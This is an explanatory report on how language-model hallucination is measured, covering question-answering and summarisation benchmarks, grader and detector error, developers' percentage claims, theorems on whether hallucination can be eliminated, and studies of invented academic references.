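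The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies, can greatly change the hallucination rate on this test. On the revised version, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. But Argon's setting was "high" both times, so a change in effort can't explain its fall from 15% to 4%. Chance can't explain it either, because those rates represent about 450 false answers on the old test and about 60 on the new one.

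The results don't fully fit the obvious explanation, which is that the questions changed. On average, models scored 2 points lower on the revised version, but Argon's index rose from 42 to 46. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%.

Errors in the old answer key could have affected Argon more than other models. A cautious model gives few false answers, so a large share of its apparent mistakes may be right answers that the key marked as wrong. If 5% of the old questions had this fault and Argon knew the answer to all of them, correcting the key would lower its false answers from 7.5% of all questions to 2.5%, and its hallucination rate from 15% to just under 6%, which is most of the observed fall. But if GPT-6 Astra knew those answers too, the same correction would have lowered its rate from 51% to about 43%, and its rate did not fall like that. The new questions might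 have offset the drop, but only by coincidence.

The new judge could also have graded some replies differently. If Argon often names a possible answer while saying that it isn't sure, the old judge might have marked those replies as incorrect and the new one as not attempted. That would lower the hallucination rate without changing the accuracy, and Argon's accuracy stayed almost the same. A model that rarely hedges would be unaffected. This explanation fits the figures better than the faulty key does, but Artificial Analysis has not tested it by publishing both judges' grades for the same replies.

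Google may also have changed the model. It was still releasing Argon to selected users at the time, though neither of the October announcements mentions a new version. The cause of the fall is unsettled, so the fall is not evidence that Google made Argon more honest in October. But Argon's hallucination rate was unusually low on both versions, at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

The revision should make future comparisons more trustworthy. Artificial Analysis published a new sample of questions, chosen so that models would score about the same on it as on the private questions. Across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is the likely reason.

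### Conversations and web search

Most people ask chatbots follow-up questions, want explanations as well as names or numbers, and often use a model that can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark closer to this kind of use than AA-Omniscience. Each of its 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming starts a conversation of several turns. The models must cite sources for their factual claims. A judge model then looks for each source online and checks whether it supports the claim.

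The researchers tested models with and without web search. Searching helped, but even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. One difficulty is that a mistake in an early reply stays in the conversation, and the model may build on it later.

This 30% isn't comparable to Argon's 4% or Fable 5.2's 57%. HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, whereas AA-Omniscience would count the same claim as a correct answer. HalluHard also checks only the claims a model chose to make, while AA-Omniscience divides the number of false answers a model gives by the number of questions it failed to get right. The 30% is also out of date as an estimate for the best models, because Claude Opus 4.5 is now several generations old.

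Both benchmarks bear on whether web search makes a model's memory unimportant. Jackson and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because a model has to know enough to search for the right thing. The Artificial Analysis announcement gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol", and will then find sources about the wrong subject. HalluHard adds that a model can find the right source and still misreport it.

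### Developers' own figures

Developers who announce that a new model hallucinates less usually give a percentage reduction. The size of that reduction depends heavily on the denominator, as a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on the original AA-Omniscience shows.

| False answers as a share of | GPT-5 (high effort) | GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49% | 19% | 62% |
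| Answers given (if none are partial) | 56% | 23% | 59% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 81% | 51% | 37% |

All three reductions are calculated from the same replies. A company could truthfully announce that it had cut hallucinations by 62%, even though it would also be true that the hallucination rate had fallen by only 37% and was still above 50%.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the testing and safety document it published with the model in August 2025, compares GPT-5's reasoning version with its predecessor, o3, on prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT. Both models could search the web. GPT-5's share of factual claims that contained an error was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower.

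These figures have different denominators (claims and responses) and count different errors, since the 65% includes minor ones. Even at the same error rate per claim, a longer response is more likely to contain an error. If 1% of claims are false, independently of one another, a response with 5 claims has a 5% chance of containing a false one, and a response with 50 has a 39% chance. A developer could therefore lower the share of faulty responses by making a model write less, without making its claims more reliable.

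OpenAI's test uses typical prompts, which are a better guide to everyday use than the deliberately difficult questions in AA-Omniscience. But outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's test because the conversations are private, and a result with web search is little evidence of what the model does without it.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain. In OpenAI's test, the share of responses with a major error fell from about 22% to 4.8%. A person who read 20 responses a day would still see about one major error a day, down from four or five.

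## Proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated

Some people cite mathematical proofs to argue that hallucination rates can never reach zero. The journalist Nicola Jones wrote in *Nature* in January 2025 that AI hallucinations "can't be stopped". Fifteen months later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a theorem about hallucination in the same journal, and concluded in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucination isn't "an inherent LLM deficiency".

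The best-known theorems cover different kinds of model and count different things as hallucinations. People often cite them for more than they prove.

### Writing text and judging text

*Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper, attributes the guessing that persists in finished chatbots to exam-style grading. It also proves a theorem about an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text by predicting the next word. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers turn into a chatbot through further training, called post-training.

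The theorem rests on the idea that a model can't reliably write valid statements if it can't tell them from invalid ones. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a quiz. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The base model takes the quiz by a simple rule: it marks a text as valid if its own probability of writing that text is above a threshold of 1/|E|. The symbols are:

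- V is the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and |V| is the number of them.
- E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |E| is the number of them.
- err is the probability that a text written by the base model is in E.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- δ is a calibration term. It is the difference between the share of training text that is above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that is.

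The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

It assumes that the training data contains no errors at all. Real training data does, so real base models may do worse.

The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a quiz item separately. The first is marking an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, and the model marks it as valid only if it writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The second is rejecting a valid text, which happens when the model writes it with a probability of 1/|E| or less. When δ is small, texts with such low probabilities make up about as much of the model's output as of the training data. The valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, so errors must account for the rest of the low-probability output.

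Suppose the training data gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them but nothing about the other 200. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |E| is 364,000 and |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the model imitates the data, 20% of its output will be about the 200 people, spread evenly over 365 dates for each. Each of these statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model marks them all as errors. This is wrong for the 200 true statements, which make up 10% of the quiz. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

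The bound is strong only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts. If every question had one right answer and one wrong one, |V|/|E| would be 1 and the bound would never rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows how many birthdays a model has failed to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate the number with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next example will be new. If a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would be of people not in the collection.

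"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors come from birthdays the model never saw, and the number that appear once is used to estimate how many of those there are. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

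The full theorem includes corrections for chance. If s is the share of training examples that appear once, N is the number of examples and w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples, but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable model can keep its error rate down to roughly s, so nobody could make the bound much stronger.

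The theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, which no model can work out from other facts. It predicts few errors of this kind for facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. Other errors have other causes, and a better model can remove some of them. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts correctly.

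### Why the bound doesn't cover every chatbot

A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem. In the birthday example, such a model would never write the true statements, so it would reject them all and misjudge half the quiz. But it would only write a sentence that the training data doesn't contain, which makes δ equal to 1. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 0.3% − 100%, which is below zero.

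Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to real text, and a model with a large δ could improve its score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training optimizes for other things, so δ can grow. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", *Why language models hallucinate* describes a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system would answer only a narrow range of questions but would not hallucinate.

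The word "calibration" causes confusion here. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the result in 2024 as *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*. In that title, "calibrated" means that a model's output matches the statistics of its training text. A chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure is badly calibrated in this sense, even if it perfectly judges its own chances of being right.

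A model that declines to answer some questions also loses some answers that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline if they judged that their two answers disagreed. According to the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, and its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

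A stricter target can require a model to withhold many more correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring that rate down to 5%. The simulated model was well calibrated overall but poor at identifying which of its answers were wrong, so a model that is better at this would withhold fewer correct answers.

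### A truth built to contradict the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the one correct answer, and their proof uses diagonalisation.

Suppose someone lists language models and numbers all possible questions. The list of models can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it, and Xu and colleagues show that such a list can include every existing model. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With yes-or-no questions, the start of the list might look like this:

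| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | Yes | No |

Every model is wrong at least once. With longer answers, the method can make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of every model numbered up to n. Model 20 is then wrong on question 20 and on every later question, so it is wrong infinitely often.

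The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. It shows that every model would give wrong answers under some imaginable set of facts, but not that every model must get the facts of geography or medicine wrong. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real tasks that are too hard for existing models. One is to write out every string of n letters using a two-letter alphabet. No chatbot could finish this for n = 40, because there are more than a trillion strings. But a chatbot could decline the task or run out of time without making anything up.

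The paper also acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover a model that never answers, and that its theorem for individual models doesn't apply to one that gets information from outside its training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Most chatbots people use can search the web.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the infinite version of the argument to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of coming up, as Suzuki, He and colleagues explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

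For example, suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a developer can make a program's chance of hallucinating as small as they like by training it on enough examples. The examples must all have acceptable answers and come from the same mix of questions that users will ask. The result holds whatever the correct answers are and whichever questions people tend to ask.

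The program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises answers to short questions and returns nothing for the rest, so the proof does not imply that hallucinations will become rare. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, far too many to collect answers for. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data could be huge. They wanted to show that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than diagonalisation. The proof establishes this, since it covers the same contrary truths that Xu and colleagues used.

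### Questions that no program can always answer

A stronger form of the computability argument uses a real mathematical problem instead of invented correct answers. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A model that has to answer every such question yes or no will therefore get some wrong.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a model that can abstain. Such a model can avoid every error, but only by leaving some answerable questions unanswered. Under a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, some statements about numbers have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can output "yes" for every statement with a proof and "no" for every statement with a disproof. A program that always finishes and is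 never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

A program allowed to run forever could search through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the question. It would be right about every statement that has a proof or a disproof, but it would never reply about the others. The limit disappears for simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly.

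Imamura presents this theorem as an application of classical results and points out that it covers the worst case and is not an estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

### Being right and leaving nothing out

A model can also avoid errors by making only a narrow range of safe statements. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only writes "I am a language model". They ask whether a model can avoid all invalid output and still have breadth, meaning the ability to produce everything valid.

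They build on *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which studies a learner that sees one valid text after another. The learner knows a list of possible rules for what is valid, but not which one is true, and nobody tells it whether its own output is valid. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the texts are whole numbers, including negative ones. Either every whole number is valid, or only those at or above some floor are valid, where the floor is zero or lower.

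The learner can avoid mistakes by producing only numbers above zero, which are valid in every case. To cover all the valid numbers, it must determine whether there is a lowest one. Suppose the lowest number it has seen is −50. If it assumes −50 is the lowest valid number but there is no lowest, it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. If it assumes there is no lowest but there is one, it will keep producing invalid numbers, and no further valid example will reveal the mistake.

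Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is new and valid, as long as the possible rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the learner usually can't also achieve breadth. Their result covers models that write one word at a time and applies whenever valid examples alone can't identify the true rule, as with most interesting collections of rules.

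The impossibility depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner that also sees examples labelled as invalid can achieve both goals for any numbered list of rules. In the number example, the learner could assume that there is no floor until it sees a number labelled as invalid, say −73. The floor must then be between −72 and −50, and further examples would determine exactly where. Post-training can provide this kind of information when people mark a model's answers as wrong.

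A learner that gives up full breadth can still keep much of it. A learner that produces every number from zero upwards never makes a mistake, and it covers about half of all whole numbers even if there is no floor. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) proved that a learner can always avoid invalid output in the long run and still cover more than a negligible share of what is valid.

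*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* overstates the trade-off when it says that Kalavasis and colleagues proved that hallucination rates below a critical threshold force a drastic loss of variety. Their main theorem has no such threshold. Under its definitions, a model hallucinates if it could produce even one invalid text, however unlikely, and lacks breadth if there is even one valid text it cannot produce.

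*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may hallucinate at a fixed rate. It proves that for every combination of error rate and coverage, there is some collection of rules for which a learner can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. The best possible trade-off therefore depends on the collection, and no single minimum error rate applies to all collections. It is still an open question when a learner can gain coverage by accepting more errors.

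### Which senses of "solved" remain possible

Together, the theorems rule out a system that answers every possible question and is never wrong, but none of the five senses of "solved" requires such a system. The original examples and any set of new ones are finite, so a system can pass both. A developer can also bring the error rate below a tolerable level by making the system decline more often, as long as it still answers enough questions to be useful. The theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data prevents this only for a base model used without further training or tools. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, such a model can't get its error rate on birthdays down to 1%. The theorems also don't prevent hallucinations from becoming so rare that ordinary users stop seeing them.

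These proofs matter most when someone deliberately searches for failures. If a system must give a definite answer to every question, a person who knows exactly how it works can in principle construct a question that it gets wrong. If the system can decline to answer, the proofs guarantee only that there are some questions with provable answers that it won't answer correctly, and it could decline all of those and never say anything false.

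Such questions are about programs and proofs, and few passengers ask a railway's chatbot about these. A timetable is finite, so a chatbot that looks up every train and declines all other questions could meet all five conditions. The theorems also do not rule out Brundage winning the legal-brief task in his bet with Marcus, because the published cases form a finite list and a program can check every citation against it.

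## Summaries of a supplied document

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, but a model that summarises a document doesn't need to remember anything, because the source is in the prompt. In tests of this task, a hallucination is a statement in the summary that the document doesn't support, and a summary without any is called faithful.

Suppose the supplied document reads, "The council closed Mill Bridge on 4 March after an inspector found cracks in two supports. Repairs will cost £340,000 and should finish by June." A faithful summary would be "Mill Bridge closed on 4 March because of cracked supports, and repairs should finish by June." An unfaithful one would be "Mill Bridge closed on 4 March after floods cracked two supports", because the document doesn't mention floods.

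A faithful summary can be false. If the repairs will really cost £430,000, a summary that repeats the passage's figure of £340,000 is wrong but faithful. The second summary would be unfaithful even if it were true that floods cracked the supports. A harder case to classify is "The council closed the bridge to protect the public". This is a natural inference, but the passage doesn't say it, and careful readers could disagree about whether it counts as supported.

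### Vectara's short news articles

The best-known test of this kind is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI systems that answer from a customer's documents. For the August 2025 version, Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and asked for a concise summary of each, based only on its text. Some models refused to summarise some documents, so Vectara scored only the 831 that every model had summarised.

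The grader is HHEM, a model that Vectara trained to detect unsupported statements. It compares a summary with its source and gives a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with ten.

By August 2025 five models had hallucination rates below 1%. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest, 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7%. Those rates amount to five and six failures in 831 summaries, so the order at the top was largely luck. Vectara graded the summaries with its own detector, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth with 0.9%.

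Some weak models did surprisingly well. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, lower than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (6.8%). Summarising a short news story faithfully may not take much ability if the model keeps close to the original wording. A program that copied out the first sentence of each article would have a rate of 0%. Vectara published the average length of each model's summaries but did not grade how useful they were.

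### Longer and harder documents

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles because the old test was close to saturated. The new set has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). About half are complex. One, from a technical manual, explains which pins on a chip control how a device starts up.

The table shows models that Vectara tested on both sets. For four of them, its announcement says only that the new rate is above 10%.

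| | Short documents, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort on the old set) | 1.4% | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Above 10% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on the old articles, but more than three times Flash-Lite's on the new ones. Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first, although Vectara had dropped many older models from the ranking by then. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

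Even within summarisation, GPT-5's hallucination rate depends on the document. The 1.4% figure is a fair guide for short news stories, but anyone who relied on it for long technical documents would have underestimated the rate at least sevenfold.

The prompt changed along with the documents. The new one tells models not to infer anything and allows summaries of up to 20% of the original length, so a long article can get a long summary. Longer summaries are more likely to contain at least one error, so GPT-5's hallucination rate could have risen even if the same share of its statements were wrong.

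The detector may also make more mistakes on the new articles. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that specialised detectors can often handle only short texts or can't do the reasoning the task requires. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer and more complex articles, but more mistakes by either the models or the detector could explain that.

Refusals can also lower a model's measured hallucination rate. On the new leaderboard, the rate covers only the articles a model summarised, and a model can appear in the top 25 if it summarised at least 95% of the full set. Suppose a model with a rate of 3.3% refused the hardest 5% of articles and would have hallucinated on half of those. Its rate on the full set would be 5.6%.

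Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations. It recommends both at the end of its announcement. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check the grading because the new articles are private.

### When most of the flags are false

A rare failure is hard to measure, even with a good detector. A detector might miss 10% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 2% of faithful ones. If a model writes 10,000 summaries and 100 of them (1%) are unfaithful, this detector will catch 90 of those and also flag 198 of the 9,900 faithful ones. Of its 288 flags, 69% are false, and the measured hallucination rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

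If t is the true rate, a is the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector misses and b is the share of faithful ones that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

| True rate | Measured rate (a = 10%, b = 2%) | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |

Halving the true rate from 10% to 5% lowers the measured rate by more than four points, but a tenfold reduction from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by less than one point. The measured rate can't fall below 2%, even if the true rate reaches zero. If a is the detector's miss rate and b is its false-positive rate, most flags are false once the true rate is below b/(1 − a + b), which is about 2.2% here. Below roughly that level, this detector can't be trusted to measure progress.

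A researcher who knew a and b exactly could correct for them. But b may differ between models, because a detector may be more accurate on some writing styles than on others. If a new model cut the true rate from 1% to 0.5% but wrote in a style that raised b from 2% to 2.5%, the measured rate would rise slightly, from 2.88% to 2.94%. The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged summaries. Checking 288 summaries is much less work than checking 10,000, and it removes the false flags, though it doesn't find the ten unfaithful summaries that the detector missed. Answers marked wrong on mathematics benchmarks need the same check when the answer key contains errors.

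Vectara's detector seems to have the opposite fault, and may miss many hallucinations. It flagged only about five of the best model's 831 summaries, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.6% of them. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists March 2026 results for several detectors. On that benchmark, every answer that Vectara's detector flagged was a real hallucination, but it found only 26.9% of the hallucinations. The detector with the best balance, RT4CHART, found 71.8%, and about 15% of its flags were false.

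If Vectara's detector missed as large a share of the hallucinations in the news summaries, a measured rate of 0.6% would mean a true rate of about 2.2%. This is only an illustration, because the test material was different and the listing doesn't give the detector's version. Comparisons between models would not be distorted if the detector missed the same share of every model's hallucinations. But if better models make subtler mistakes, the detector will miss a larger share of them, and the models will seem to improve faster than they do.

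### Google DeepMind's panel of judges

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced in December 2024, uses several general-purpose language models as judges instead of one trained detector. It has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests include questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries. One request is for the outcomes of a French hospital's study of pregnancies in women over 40. A response passes only if the document supports every claim in the response that needs support.

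In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model's score was the share of its responses that a judge passed, averaged over the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues used three because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than those of other models.

The judges also disqualify responses that avoid the request, so a model can't pass by copying out one safe sentence. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply fails because it doesn't answer the question. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and dropped Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place.

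The rule disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it, so it catches only the worst responses, as Jacovi and colleagues intended. On a set of responses that people had labelled, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the same requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps about half of the requests private (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

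By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

Changing the judges seems to have made a large difference. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from before the change. With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same set of requests, so its failure rate roughly doubled, from 12.2% to 25.8%. Google reported the first figure itself, and the preview may have differed a little from the final model.

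### How often judges agree with people

Both research teams compared their judges with human raters on a few hundred responses. This table's figures for the newer judges are calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Judge | Faithful responses it wrongly failed | Unfaithful responses it wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 5% | 56% |
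| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 11% | 45% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 27% | 32% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human raters on 87% of responses, but a judge that passed every response would have done about as well, because most of them were faithful. Both teams therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful responses. On this measure, the new judges scored about 65 out of 100, and the old ones between 53 and 60 on the same responses. The two versions used different test responses, so the first three rows of the table aren't directly comparable with the last two.

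These error rates suggest a ceiling on leaderboard scores. A model that never made an unsupported claim would still score only about 78%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail 17% of its responses and GPT-5 would fail 27%. GPT-5.2's 76.2% is already close to that ceiling. The same calculation for the first three judges gives a ceiling of about 89%, just above the 87.8% that Google reported for its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview.

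FACTS Grounding may therefore be nearly saturated, even though its best published score seems to leave much room for improvement. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2's score would mean that about 5% of its responses were unfaithful, not 24%. That estimate is very rough because the judges' error rates come from only 320 responses, and the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about 15%. The judges may also make different mistakes with different models, and some of their disagreements with the human raters may be the raters' mistakes.

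### Two leaderboards in different orders

Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding rank models in essentially unrelated orders, which suggests that they measure different things. The comparison covers the nine models that appear in both the first FACTS Grounding results and Vectara's August 2025 list. Of these, o1-mini had the second-lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's test (1.4%) but the second-worst score on FACTS Grounding (62.0%). Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest hallucination rate on Vectara's test, whichever of its two listed versions is used, but came third on FACTS Grounding.

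The tests use different documents, requests and graders, so their disagreement doesn't show which one measures faithfulness better. But a developer could choose whichever test suited its model, and a buyer would do better to test models on the kind of document the models will have to summarise.

Vectara also argues that faithfulness in summaries is a good guide to how truthful a model is overall, but Cheng and colleagues' results offer little support for this. Across the 15 models they tested, the correlation between scores on FACTS Grounding and scores on factual questions answered from memory was only about 0.3. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on the memory questions and 14th on FACTS Grounding.

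## Invented academic references

An academic reference is easier to check than a summary, because the cited work either exists or doesn't, while deciding whether a document supports a summary takes careful reading. In most studies, a reference counts as hallucinated if no published work has its title. Researchers have measured how often this happens by asking models for references and by checking the references in published papers.

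The two kinds of study seem to disagree. In the largest counts of published papers, invented references were still increasing when the data ended. But at the end of November, *Weekend reads* (2026), Retraction Watch's round-up of news about scientific publishing, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

### The same prompts, three years later

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works the reviews cited. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Many invented references put real researchers' names on made-up titles, as Naser notes in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), and this makes them hard to spot.

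Other early studies got different figures, partly because they counted differently. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) asked the chatbots for studies of shoulder injuries and counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard.

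Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models as part of a retest of 50 published findings. Their panel had 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some models still did. In a commentary on the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) writes that the best current models are at or close to zero, and that anything above 0.00% is too high.

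Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the trend across their models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Here, the threshold would be about 11% of references invented. A few models can still show the effect strongly even when a finding has expired, so the label describes the overall trend and doesn't guarantee how any particular model behaves.

A model that gave 636 real references in a row could still invent about one in 210, by the zero-failure bound. The rate could be somewhat higher, because references in the same review are not independent. The rate of invented references also depends on the topic. Naser describes an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

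### Ten cheaper models

Naser's own audit, from March 2026, had much worse results. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, and collected 69,557. A program looked up each one in three scholarly databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and the rest split between authors and year. A reference that scored below 80 in all three counted as hallucinated.

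| | References given | Counted as hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 406 | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 2,448 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 3,542 | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,781 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 4,421 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 3,885 | 56.8% |

These rates are somewhat too high. Another model searched the web for 75 of the lowest-scoring references and found that 8 were real. Of 75 with scores between 65 and 79, which the published rates also appear to count as hallucinated, 71 were real. Both errors raise the rates, although Naser calls the rates conservative.

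Even after a generous correction, several of these models invented references about as often as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, because most of the ten are small or cheap models, none is among the best of late 2026, and Naser chose models that could answer without a search engine. But people use such models, and newer versions don't always invent fewer references. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, while GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini.

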